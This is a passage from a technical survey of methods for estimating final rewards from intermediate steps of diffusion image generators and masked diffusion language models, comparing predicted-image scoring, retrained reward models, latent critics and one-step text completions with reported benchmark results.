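For Flux, the early scores put about 63% of pairs in the right order at step 7, 76% at step 14 and 85% at step 21. The ranking is therefore only moderately better than chance after a fifth of the generation, and becomes fairly reliable after about half. The three generators give similar results. The paper does not name the reward model behind these numbers.

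Flux makes no random choices after the initial noise, so the disagreement comes entirely from the guessed image and from how the reward model scores it. Adding randomness to the sampler would not help, since Yu and colleagues found that a random sampler for Flux gave lower rewards than the deterministic one, even with 105 steps instead of 35.

*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) shows predicted clean images from successive steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The layout and main objects appear very early, and fine detail follows. A reward that depends on which objects are present and where they are can therefore give useful scores long before the image is finished.

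At most steps, the guessed images' ImageReward scores correlate more strongly with final scores than their HPS scores do. ImageReward and HPS are both models of human preference, and ImageReward scores an image on its quality and how well it matches its prompt. The correlations pool images from different prompts, however, which can overstate the agreement.

A more direct test compares candidates for the same prompt. Guimarães and Perona kept the better half of eight candidates a quarter of the way through generation, and the eventual best candidate survived about 80% of the time. When they kept the better two of four candidates at the midpoint, it survived about 90% of the time. Random selection would keep it 50% of the time in both cases.

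Except on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best surviving candidate scored on average only about 0.01 ImageReward points below the best of the original group. Since the best candidate survived 80% of the time, the average loss when it was dropped was about 0.05 points. For comparison, choosing the best of four finished SDXL images instead of generating just one raised the score from 0.43 to 1.10. The early scores apparently misrank mostly candidates with similar final scores.

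Early scores help less when fine detail decides the outcome. On SDXL, the pruning method of Guimarães and Perona matched prompts better than the other methods they compared, both in automatic tests and with human judges. On HPS, which also reflects visual appeal, it scored 0.294, while the best competing method scored 0.302. A competing tree search still scored higher when HPS guided both methods, with 0.311 against 0.304.

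### Generators that need only a few steps

The guess should be more accurate when the generator was trained to produce an image in a few steps. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that can make a usable image in one step. Part of SD-Turbo's training rewards outputs that a second network cannot distinguish from real images. This discourages blurry averages, so the Jensen gap should be smaller for its one-step guesses than for those of an ordinary diffusion model.

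For 128 samples, Zhang and colleagues compared the mean score of the guess after a given number of steps with the mean score of final images from runs of that length. They did not compare the guesses with the final images of the longer runs that produced them. The two means are equal at one step because the guess is then the output of a one-step run. The table shows the differences for longer runs.

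| Reward model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | Standard deviation between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 | about 0.4 |
| ImageReward | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| HPSv2 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| PickScore | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 | about 0.8 |

All the differences are much smaller than the variation between samples, and Zhang and colleagues take this as support for using the guess as a surrogate. But equal means do not imply a correct ranking, since the reversed surrogate in the first table above has the same mean as the true values and puts every pair in the wrong order.

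Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on ranking, and argue that the ranking holds because rewards change slowly as the compressed image changes. With rewards rescaled from 0 to 1, the largest change they found was about 0.0025 per unit of distance.

This limit is loose because distances between compressed images are large. An SD-Turbo image at its usual resolution has 16,384 compressed numbers. If two images differ by 0.5 in each, they are 64 units apart, and the limit allows their rewards to differ by 0.16, so it cannot guarantee that two close candidates are ranked correctly. The comparison shows that the guess has about the right average score on SD-Turbo, but it provides no evidence about ranking, and the result may not hold for ordinary generators.

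### The bias towards cartoon-like images

Yu and colleagues found that, on ordinary generators, reward models systematically give higher early scores to candidates whose guesses look like simple cartoons, with strong edges and flat areas of color. They illustrate this with images that are 60% complete. Candidates with rich detail look blurry at that stage and get low scores, even if they would look better once finished.

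The bias arises because fine texture forms last. A cartoon has little fine texture, so its guess already looks much like the finished picture. A detailed photograph may have many small features that haven't formed yet, and the guess averages them into blur. If the reward model rewards sharp detail, the guess's score will fall furthest below the final score for images with the most detail still to form.

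The cartoon is like candidate A above, with a higher score now and little left to gain, and the photograph is like candidate B. The reward model's limited training on blurry images may add to the effect, but the experiments do not separate the two causes. The error differs between candidates for the same prompt, so subtracting the group's average score does not remove it, and a search that discards low scorers early will tend to keep the cartoons.

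### Retraining the reward model on guesses

To correct the bias, Yu and colleagues retrained the reward model on predicted clean images. They call the method noise-aware reward fine-tuning, or NARF. It works as follows:

1. Take 5,000 prompts and generate four images for each with Flux.
2. At chosen steps, save the decoded predicted clean image.
3. Score the finished image of the same run with the original reward model.
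4. Train a copy of the reward model to predict this final score from the saved guess, using squared error.

No human labels are necessary, because the original reward model supplies the targets.

This works because squared error leads the network to predict an average, as it does in the generator's own training. This is a standard result that Tinits and Mann also derive. NARF applies squared error to final scores instead of images, so the retrained model approximates the average final score of runs whose guesses look alike, rather than the score of an average image. The model can learn, for example, that a certain kind of blur usually turns into attractive detail.

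Yu and colleagues added two techniques to the basic recipe. The first is a curriculum that starts with late, almost clean guesses and gradually moves to noisier ones, saving a separate set of weights for each step. The second, Repel, makes the four images for a prompt more varied. During the first steps of generation, it finds pairs of very similar internal features in different images and pushes them apart. Without Repel, the images for a prompt are often so alike that the reward model has few differences to learn from.

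The next table gives the results after retraining. The reward model learned only from Flux images, so the other two rows test whether the correction transfers.

| Generator | Tau, step 7 | Tau, step 14 | Tau, step 21 | Recall, step 7 | Recall, step 14 | Recall, step 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 0.410 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.812 | 0.922 | 0.962 |
| SD 3 Medium | 0.351 | 0.576 | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.861 | 0.940 |
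| SDXL | 0.361 | 0.506 | 0.614 | 0.741 | 0.832 | 0.909 |

The improvement is largest at step 7, where the share of correctly ordered Flux pairs rises from 63% to about 71%. The gains on the other two generators are smaller but still clear, which suggests that the retrained model has learned something about unfinished images in general, not only those from Flux.

However, waiting seven more steps helps more than retraining. The retrained model has a lower tau at step 7 (0.410) than the original model has at step 14 (0.521), and it also has a lower tau at step 14 than the original has at step 21. NARF lets a search discard candidates more reliably before running those extra steps.

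Most of the early gain comes from retraining. With retraining alone, without the curriculum or Repel, tau on Flux was 0.396 at step 7 and 0.636 at step 14. At step 21, retraining alone raised tau only from 0.693 to 0.699, and Repel accounts for the further rise to 0.736. The curriculum made little difference. At step 7, tau was slightly higher with Repel alone (0.417) than with both techniques (0.410).

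### The effect on search at equal compute

Yu and colleagues used the retrained models in a search called DOG-Trim. It starts many candidates with Repel switched on, scores their guessed images every seven steps, and keeps the better half each time. The retrained models score the guesses at steps 7, 14 and 21, and the original model scores those at step 28 and the finished images. Each search could use as much computation as generating six full images, which is enough to start about 15 candidates if decoding and scoring are not counted.

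With ImageReward as the grader, a single image scored 0.994 on average, the best of six finished images 1.385, and the DOG-Trim result 1.682. According to the paper's abstract, DOG-Trim improves on a single image by around twice as much as the best existing method does. In the detailed results, the ratio is about 1.8 for ImageReward, 1.5 for HPSv2.1 and 1.1 for PickScore. When the search used all three graders together, the ratios ranged from 1.0 to 1.9.

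These totals combine the effects of pruning, Repel and NARF. A second experiment, on a different set of prompts, separates them.

| Search | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 0.3114 | 22.89 | 1.163 |
| Pruning only | 0.3338 | 23.63 | 1.582 |
| Pruning and Repel | 0.3409 | 23.56 | 1.603 |
| Pruning and NARF | 0.3349 | 23.72 | 1.820 |
| All three | 0.3443 | 23.67 | 1.843 |

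Adding NARF to pruning increases the gain over a single image by 57% for ImageReward, 12% for PickScore and 5% for HPSv2.1, where Repel matters more. Pruning with the original, biased scores already provides most of the gain for all three reward models. A better early ranking therefore helps, but how much depends heavily on the reward model.

### What retraining cannot recover

NARF trains the reward model to predict the original model's final scores, including that model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues show cases where their search favored needlessly complex backgrounds or people with oversized heads. In others, the chosen image contradicted a negation in the prompt, such as "no mattress" for a bed frame. A more accurate early estimate of a flawed reward lets the search exploit the flaws more efficiently. Each new reward model also requires its own retraining.

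Retraining cannot restore detail that is missing from the guess. If two candidates have nearly identical guesses but will finish differently, the retrained model must give them nearly the same score, at best the average of their final scores. Yu and colleagues call this loss of information severe at early steps, which is consistent with a tau of only 0.410 at step 7.

With a random sampler, part of the final score depends on noise that the sampler has not yet drawn, so no estimate could predict that part. With a deterministic sampler like the one in Flux, the noisy image already determines the finished picture. In a flow model, the noisy image is a mixture of the predicted clean image and the predicted noise, x_t = (1−t)·x̂₀ + t·x̂₁. The reward model receives only x̂₀, and any information about the finished picture that x̂₀ lacks must therefore be in x̂₁.

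## Estimating an image's reward from the noisy state itself

Developers can train a network to estimate the expected final reward directly from the noisy latent z_t (the compressed image in progress), the time step t and the prompt y. In reinforcement learning, such a network is called a critic. It replaces guessing the final image, decoding the guess and scoring it, so it needs no decoder. It also receives the information that a one-step guess leaves out.

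### Why regression gives the value

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, run the generator to the end, score the picture, and use this score R as the label for the intermediate states of the run. The critic V_φ then minimizes the squared error

L(φ) = E[ (V_φ(z_t, t, y) − R)² ].

Consider all runs that pass through one state s, and let v be the critic's output there. The average error splits into two parts:

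E[ (v − R)² | s ] = (v − E[R | s])² + Var(R | s).

The critic can't change the variance, so the loss is lowest when v equals the value, E[R | s]. A perfectly trained critic therefore has no Jensen gap. NARF uses the same property of squared error, but applies it only to decoded guesses.

In the one-pixel example, where the guess scored 1, the critic's labels are 1 in 72% of runs and 0 in the rest, so its best output is 0.72, the correct value. (To learn the soft value instead, one can regress on exp(R/β) and take β times the logarithm of the output.)

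In practice, the same state almost never occurs twice in training, so a critic has to pool labels from states that it treats as similar. Each label is also partly random. In the pixel example, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.45, so estimating the value to within 0.01 takes about 2,000 of them.

### A critic made from the generator

Liang and colleagues start the critic from a copy of the generator, which can already process noisy latents. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they add small attention layers at three depths and a head that turns their output into a single number. PPO uses the critic's estimates to compute advantages.

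The critic trains alone for a short time before the generator's training begins. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 15 rounds of this warm-up raised the final GenEval score from 0.542 to 0.639. A warm-up of 100 rounds raised it only to 0.593, and it is unclear why the longer warm-up helped less.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training with the critic raised GenEval from 0.201 to 0.976, while GRPO reached 0.962 with the same number of images. The starting score is far below the 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO experiments, probably because Liang and colleagues switched off the technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. The critic's lead was larger on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 0.639 against 0.589.

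They also trained on three rewards at once, with a separate output head for each. A single shared head has to fit rewards with different scales, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it reached a GenEval score of 0.424, compared with 0.499 for separate heads. On the larger generator, the critic scored higher than GRPO on GenEval (0.924 against 0.771) but lower on HPSv2.1 (0.313 against 0.339), so part of the GenEval gain may come from a different balance between the rewards.

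In another experiment, Liang and colleagues compared the latent critic with critics that score decoded guesses. They built these critics from CLIP, BLIP (another network trained on images and text) and HPSv2.1, the reward they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximize.

| Critic | Final HPSv2.1 score | Seconds to compute values | Seconds to train the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on decoded guesses | 0.332 | 33 | 78 |
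| HPSv2.1 on decoded guesses | 0.350 | 28 | 52 |
| BLIP on decoded guesses | 0.361 | 35 | 86 |
| Latent critic | 0.391 | 10 | 20 |

The latent critic was faster and led to a better generator. But the final score measures the critic's predictions only indirectly, and the critics also differ in architecture and earlier training, so some of the gain may not come from reading the latent.

### Training on noised dataset images

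Labelled runs take a lot of computation unless the generator is already producing them for training. Adding noise to existing images with known scores takes less computation. However, *VaLoP* (2026) points out that a network trained this way learns the average reward of the dataset's images rather than that of the images the generator produces.

Suppose the images in a dataset score 0.2 on average, and the generator's images for a certain prompt score 0.8. Close to full noise, the latent contains almost no information about the finished image, so the network's best prediction is about 0.2, although the value is about 0.8. At low noise, the latent largely determines the image, so the difference between the dataset and the generator's images matters little.

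*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* has this problem because it trains its model on dataset images with an empty prompt, while the generator works from real prompts. In *VaLoP*'s tests, the gradient of such a model became less accurate as the noise increased. Evaluating the model at a less noisy state later in the run, and carrying the gradient back to the current state, reduced the error. Training on the generator's own images removes the mismatch, but the labels still depend partly on chance, and on average their variance grows with the noise level.

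The diffusion-based reward model, or DRM, learns from human choices instead of scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *DRM*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference, collected 1.4 million pairs of images in which people had preferred one to the other. They add noise to both images at the same random time step and train the network with the loss

−log σ( s_win − s_lose ),

where s_win and s_lose are its scores for the two noisy images and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Ideally, the score difference then gives the log-odds that a person would prefer the first finished image. The scores have no absolute scale, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. DRM can therefore rank candidates, but it doesn't estimate the generator's expected final reward.

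The network is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without its last three layers, plus a small scoring head. On a test set of human choices, it picked the preferred image 74.0% of the time without noise, 73.0% at time step 500 and 65.1% at time step 750, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. Most of the preference information therefore survives moderate noise. However, the test pairs are finished images with noise added afterwards, so accuracy may differ on competing candidates from a single generator.

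The generator's earlier training made a large difference. At a resolution of 256 pixels, a network that started from the generator's weights reached 71.9% after one pass over the data, compared with 59.3% for one that started from random weights.

In the main training experiment, Zhang and colleagues draw six random next states from the current one, score them with DRM, and compute each state's advantage within the group. This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on HPSv3, a newer preference model, from 8.95 to 10.28. Using DRM only on finished images gave 10.07, so most of the gain came from the reward model and the rest from scoring every step. The stepwise method also converged about 3.5 times faster in GPU hours.

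DRM can also steer a frozen generator by keeping the best of several candidate next states at each step. With six candidates, this raised HPSv3 to 9.49 and took 3.4 times as long as plain sampling. The candidates differ only in their added noise, so the generator makes one prediction for all six.

Some latent reward models are meant only for finished images. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) add only 0.5% noise to a finished latent, because they expect heavy noise to corrupt the content the model should judge. Their model skips the decoder and runs 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3. It reached 77.6% on the HPDv3 test of human choices, compared with 74.0% for DRM, but it started from a larger generator.

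### How much luck a label contains

The noise in the labels depends on the sampler. *TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward of a noisy state as its value, which is the expected score of the finished image. With a random sampler, the score of one finish is a single draw from the possible scores. Such labels are correct on average under this definition, so their only problem is variance, although the paper at one point calls them biased. With a deterministic sampler, only one finish is possible, and its score is the exact value of every state along the run.

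With exact labels, all states in a deterministic run have the same value because they lead to the same image. The gain at each step is therefore zero, so it can't show which step helped. The network can still learn which kinds of states lead to good images from comparisons between runs.

The function may also be hard to learn at high noise. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) mixed a little fresh noise into noisy latents and measured how much the final ImageReward score changed. The change per unit of distance between the original and perturbed latents grew with the noise level. Two similar early states can therefore have very different labels, even when each label is exact.

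TDM-R1 applies the idea to a generator that makes an image in four deterministic steps. Each round works as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt, and score the finished images.
2. Split the runs into those above the group's mean reward and the rest, and give more weight to runs far from the mean.
3. Train the surrogate to score the intermediate states of the better runs higher.
4. Update the generator along the gradient of the surrogate, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

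The surrogate is itself a diffusion model. It adds noise to a state and gives a high score if it predicts the denoising better than a reference model, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the surrogate's own. Because this score is differentiable, the generator can learn from graders that only count objects or read text.

GenEval accuracy rose from 61% to 92% with four network calls per image. Flow-GRPO achieves a similar result on the original multi-step model, which needs 80 calls. ImageReward, which was not used in training, also rose, from 0.99 to 1.11. When Luo and colleagues replaced the deterministic sampler with a random one, training was slower and ended at a lower score, as expected from their argument.

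### A surrogate for two-step generators

LaSRO, the method of Jia and colleagues, also makes arbitrary rewards differentiable. Its generator makes an image in two steps, and the first step already outputs a clean latent. The surrogate scores the output of either step and learns from pairs of decoded outputs that the real grader has ranked. Its score for the first output therefore measures the quality of that output as an image, rather than forecasting the quality of the final image.

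This suits generators with so few steps. In a two-step generator, the second step is deterministic, so a policy-gradient update can credit only the first, while the surrogate's gradient reaches both. LaSRO raised the average ImageReward of two-step images from 0.781 to 0.998, compared with 0.836 for the best competing method. It raised the average for one-step images from 0.609 to 0.946.

The next table compares the four designs. Their results come from different generators and graders, so they do not rank the methods.

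| Method | Input | Training target | Reported training effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent critic | Noisy latent, time step, prompt | Final reward of the same run | 300 rounds on 8 or 32 H100 GPUs, including the generator | GenEval 0.201 to 0.976 |
| DRM | Noisy latent, time step, prompt | Human choice between two images | One pass over 1.4 million pairs on 64 H20 GPUs | HPSv3 8.95 to 10.28 |
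| TDM-R1 | Latent from one of four steps, prompt | Better and worse runs in a group | Surrogate update in every round | GenEval 0.61 to 0.92 |
| LaSRO | Clean latent from either step, prompt | Better and worse outputs by their own reward | About 60 hours on 8 H100 GPUs, including the generator | ImageReward 0.781 to 0.998 |

### Similarity to the finished latent

A much cheaper stand-in requires no trained network. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*, compute the cosine similarity S_t between each intermediate latent and the final one. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The gain from one step to the next,

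ΔS_t = S_t − S_{t+1},

determines how much of the run's advantage the step receives (t counts down during generation). Steps with larger gains get more weight, and negative gains count as zero.

To test this, Li and colleagues decoded the intermediate latents of 511 runs with 16 steps each and scored the resulting pictures. The similarity gains had a Pearson correlation of 0.909 with the reward gains, and the two measures agreed on the order of 84% of pairs of steps. The step with the largest similarity gain was on average only 0.74 steps from the step with the largest reward gain.

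These figures compare steps within a run and say nothing about which of two images will score higher. Much of the agreement may come from the noise schedule. In a flow model, suppose that the noise and the finished latent are unrelated and equally long, and that the path between them is straight. The similarity is then

S_t = (1−t) / √((1−t)² + t²),

which is the same for every image. It rises from 0 at t = 1 to 0.32, 0.71, 0.95 and finally 1 over four equal steps. The reward of the decoded picture also rises as noise disappears, so the two gains could correlate strongly even if similarity revealed nothing about the particular image. A useful comparison would be a fixed set of weights that depends only on the step.

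The weights can still help training. When Flux was trained on three rewards, this weighting alone raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.299 to 0.310. DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO that gives every step equal credit, raised it to 0.302. ImageReward, which was not one of the three, rose from 1.10 to 1.26 with the weighting but fell to 1.02 with DanceGRPO.

However, because the method needs the finished latent, it can only divide credit after the run is over. It can't forecast a reward or identify a poor candidate early. A step towards a bad image also produces a large similarity gain, so only the final reward determines whether the update makes that step more or less likely.

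### What trained estimators require

Scoring a guess at the final image works with any existing generator and reward model, but a trained estimator first needs labelled examples. For GenEval, Liang and colleagues generated 3,840 images per round for 300 rounds, or about 1.15 million in total. Reinforcement learning has to generate and score these images anyway, so the labels require little extra computation. For a search with a frozen generator, producing the labels is additional work.

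The estimator also has to be updated as the generator changes during training. A guess at the finished image adapts automatically, since the current generator produces it. Liang and colleagues update their critic throughout training. LaSRO makes one surrogate update per generator update for ImageReward, but 50 surrogate updates for every 10 generator updates when the reward measures how well a caption of the image matches the prompt. In TDM-R1's text-rendering experiment, a frozen surrogate gave slower progress and a lower final score than one that kept learning.

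An estimator can also fail on prompts unlike those in its training data. Jia and colleagues tested their trained generator on prompts from a separate collection, and its rewards improved there, but this checks the estimator only indirectly. To check it directly, one could stop runs for new prompts at several noise levels, finish the generation from each state several times, and compare the average rewards with the predictions separately for each prompt.

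*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* tries to reduce the risk by connecting part of a diffusion model to part of an existing reward model. The combined model then needs only light adaptation, which should preserve more of what the reward model learned from its original, broader data.

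## Filling every blank at once in masked diffusion language models

At each step, a masked diffusion language model computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every blank, but normal generation fills only a few blanks, often two. (The models work with tokens, but whole words make simpler examples.) If we put the most likely word in every blank, we get a complete text at once. This one-step completion requires no extra model call, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

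Let x_t be the text with t steps to go, and let x̂_{0|t} be its one-step completion. The surrogate reward is

V̂(x_t) = r(x̂_{0|t}).

The grader still has to run once for every completion. This takes almost no time when it compares two numbers, but longer when it runs a program's unit tests.

A one-step completion consists of ordinary words, unlike the blurry predicted clean image, so a grader can read it like any other text. But the words may not fit together.

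### Likely words that conflict

Suppose a sentence has two blanks, one for a city and one for its country. The model assigns probability 0.4 to the pair "Paris, France", 0.3 to "Madrid, Spain" and 0.3 to "Seville, Spain". The reward is 1 if the city is in the country and 0 otherwise.

A generator that fills one blank at a time always succeeds, so the value is 1. If it chooses Paris first, the next model call gives France a probability of 1. If it chooses Spain first, the next call gives Madrid and Seville 0.5 each, and both are correct.

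A single call predicts each blank separately. The most likely city is Paris, with probability 0.4, and the most likely country is Spain, with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The one-step completion is therefore "Paris, Spain", and the surrogate reward is 0.

Sampling each blank from its own probabilities gives a consistent pair with probability

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.52.

Averaging many such samples would bring the estimate closer to 0.52 rather than 1, because each sample still draws the two words independently.

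The surrogate can also be too high. If one blank remains and the right word has a probability of 0.6, the completion scores 1. But a generator that samples its words succeeds only 60% of the time, so the value is 0.6.

Both errors tend to shrink as the text fills up. Each new word gives the model more information about the remaining blanks, and fewer blanks are left to conflict. In the example, the completion is correct once either blank is filled. In longer texts, the improvement depends on which words have been filled in. For instance, a model that works in blocks leaves a solution's final answer blank until it reaches the block containing it.

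In *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured how good these completions are. They trained LLaDA with diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for masked diffusion models, and used it to generate answers of 128 tokens in 64 steps. They stopped generation at various steps and filled all remaining blanks in one pass. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

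| Steps before filling the rest | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 13.0 |
| 32 | 6.6 | 24.3 |
| 48 | 19.5 | 50.0 |
| 64 (normal generation) | 33.2 | 72.6 |

In this test, the generator always took the most likely words, so each unfinished text could end in only one way, and the average value at every step equals the figure in the last row. On GSM8K, the one-step completion therefore underestimates the average value by 48 percentage points halfway through and by 23 points after three quarters of the steps. These averages do not measure how well the completions rank candidates.

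### Using the completion as a baseline

Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, use one-step completions in training. Their method, EGSPO-SA, treats each denoising step as an action. For a run that ends in the text x₀, the step from x_{t+1} to x_t gets the estimated advantage

Â_t = r(x₀) − r(x̂_{0|t+1}).

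This is positive if gradual generation ended with a better text than filling every blank at once would have produced. The method adds it to the final reward with a weight λ:

r(x₀) + λÂ_t = (1+λ)·r(x₀) − λ·r(x̂_{0|t+1}).

With λ = 1 and rewards of 0 or 1, the possible results are:

| Finished text | One-step completion before the step | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 2 |
| Correct | Correct | 1 |
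| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | −1 |

The method then subtracts the average coefficient across answers to the same prompt. Steps get the largest coefficient when they lead to a solution that was not yet available in one pass, and the smallest when they belong to a run that lost an available solution.

The advantage reflects later steps as well as the current one, because r(x₀) depends on all of them. The completion serves as a baseline. It comes from the text before the step and does not depend on the action, so its errors do not change the average gradient, at least before the approximations used in practical training. An inaccurate completion can still make the update noisier.

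Computing the update for every step would take too long. An ordinary language model can compute the probabilities of all words in a finished answer in one pass, but a masked diffusion model needs a separate pass for each partially filled text. EGSPO-SA therefore updates on only 8 of 128 steps, or 16 for programming tasks. It chooses the steps with the highest entropy, meaning those at which the model is least certain which words to fill in. Kunde and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error from omitting the other steps:

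error ≤ B · max|A| · Σ H_t,

where the sum runs over the omitted steps, H_t is the entropy at step t, A is the advantage, and B limits how sharply the model's predictions can change with its weights. Omitting the steps with the lowest entropy makes the bound as small as possible.

The bound may be loose, so Kunde and colleagues also compared the resulting updates with the update over all 128 steps. On GSM8K, the cosine similarity was 0.72 for the 8 highest-entropy steps, 0.25 for evenly spaced steps and 0.24 for random ones. The highest-entropy steps were somewhat concentrated in the middle of generation, when several continuations were still plausible.

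The update also treats the choice of which blanks to fill at each step as fixed, so it does not train this choice directly. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes a similar omission in earlier work. Kunde and colleagues argue that training affects the choice indirectly, because the sampler is more likely to fill a blank early when a word for that blank becomes more probable.

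### Results with and without the step term

Setting λ = 0 removes only the one-step completions. Kunde and colleagues call this version EGSPO. The table compares it with the full method on LLaDA-8B and on Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from an ordinary language model. Each score is the best accuracy, in percent, across answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The Sudoku puzzles have 4 × 4 cells, and the mathematics problems in MATH500 are harder than those in GSM8K.

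| Model and task | Before training | EGSPO | EGSPO-SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Sudoku | 11.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| LLaDA, Countdown | 20.7 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 78.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| Dream, Sudoku | 14.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| Dream, Countdown | 17.4 | 76.6 | 82.4 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 81.3 | 82.3 | 86.1 |
| Dream, MATH500 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 47.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the puzzles comes without the step term. With the term, LLaDA solves about 2 more of the 256 Sudoku test puzzles, and all four differences on this model are small enough to be due to chance. Across both models and all three lengths, however, EGSPO-SA was ahead in 11 of 12 puzzle comparisons and tied in the other. On programming tasks with LLaDA, the term raised the best accuracy from 40.2% to 44.5% on HumanEval and from 50.6% to 51.1% on MBPP.

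### Does it help when parts of the solution are in place?

Kunde and colleagues expect the step term to help when the reward of the completion predicts the final reward. They argue that in Sudoku and Countdown, intermediate texts gradually settle parts of the solution. In mathematics, the answer may depend on reasoning that is still blank, which would explain the mixed results there.

The mathematics results fit this explanation poorly. On GSM8K, the step term lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for LLaDA but raised it by 3.8 for Dream. On MATH500, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points for LLaDA and lowered it by 2.6 for Dream. An explanation based only on the task can't account for opposite effects on the same benchmark. Dream's gain on GSM8K is the difference in the table least likely to be due to chance in the choice of test questions, since GSM8K has 1,319 test problems.

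In measurements by Xie and colleagues, the quality of one-step completions depended on the model's training as well as on the task. Halfway through generation, completions from their diffu-GRPO model reached a third of its final accuracy on GSM8K but only a fifth on Countdown. For a model trained with their own method, the corresponding figures were 42% on GSM8K and 53% on Countdown. These results therefore don't show that completions are worse in mathematics.

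The claim about Sudoku is also doubtful for LLaDA. In the examples that Kunde and colleagues print, the model begins with general remarks about the rules and writes the grid at the end, so the grid stays blank while the model writes the earlier blocks.

Differences in λ further complicate the comparison. For LLaDA, λ stayed at 1 on Sudoku and at 0.2 on GSM8K. On Countdown and MATH500, it started at 1 and halved every 500 training steps, reaching 1/16 after 2,000 steps. Training lasted about 10,000 steps on Countdown and 6,000 on MATH500, so LLaDA's two largest gains on puzzles and mathematics came on tasks where the step term had almost disappeared for most of training.

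One experiment supports the broader idea that better completions give a more useful signal. On Sudoku, Kunde and colleagues tried a λ that rose from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. It worked about as well as a constant 1, whereas a constant 0.5 was slower and ended lower. Giving early completions less weight apparently did little harm, as one would expect if late completions provide most of the useful signal. A more direct test would compare the rewards of completions with final rewards for several answers to the same prompt, separately for each task and step.

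### Comparing several fillings of the same text

EGSPO-SA compares one completion with the finished text. Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, instead compare several completions with one another. Their method, DiSPO, works as follows:

1. Generate an answer normally and store the model's predictions at each step.
2. Choose one intermediate text from the run.
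3. Sample two different fillings of all its blanks from the stored predictions.
4. Score both, and subtract their average from each score to get the advantages.
5. Update only the probabilities of the newly filled words, and add this update to that of an existing training method.

Because the fillings start from the same text, any difference in their rewards must come from the words in the blanks. In the city example, comparing "Paris, France" with "Paris, Spain" makes France more likely and Spain less likely.

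However, DiSPO improves the average reward from filling every blank at once, which differs from the average reward under normal generation. In the example, filling both blanks at once gives a consistent pair with probability 0.52. If the probabilities of Paris and France both fall from 0.4 to 0.2, this rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. On average, the update therefore moves the model towards Spanish cities, even though "Paris, France" is correct and normal generation already succeeds every time. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits this loss of variety. Training on such fillings may also help, since generators usually fill more than one blank per call.

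Oba and colleagues added DiSPO to diffu-GRPO and to SPG, which trains with upper and lower bounds on the probability of a text. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy in percent, averaged over the three answer lengths.

| Task | diffu-GRPO | diffu-GRPO with DiSPO | SPG | SPG with DiSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 14.1 | 31.4 | 26.2 | 43.5 |
| Countdown | 33.9 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
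| MATH500 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 37.4 | 38.5 |

DiSPO improved every average, with the largest gains on puzzles. The Sudoku scores are far below those of EGSPO-SA, but the training also differed. Kunde and colleagues trained on Sudoku for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the diffu-GRPO runs here lasted 3,800 steps with a rate about six to ten times lower.

Early texts provided little signal because their two fillings usually earned equal rewards, and DiSPO learns nothing from such pairs. The rewards differed for only 4.5% of the texts tested in the first 30% of generation, compared with 43.8% in the last 30%. Choosing mostly late texts therefore gave a higher average Sudoku accuracy (23.3%) than choosing uniformly (21.9%) or choosing mostly early texts (19.4%). These runs gave DiSPO's update a weight of 0.1, and raising it to 0.5 produced the 31.4% in the table.

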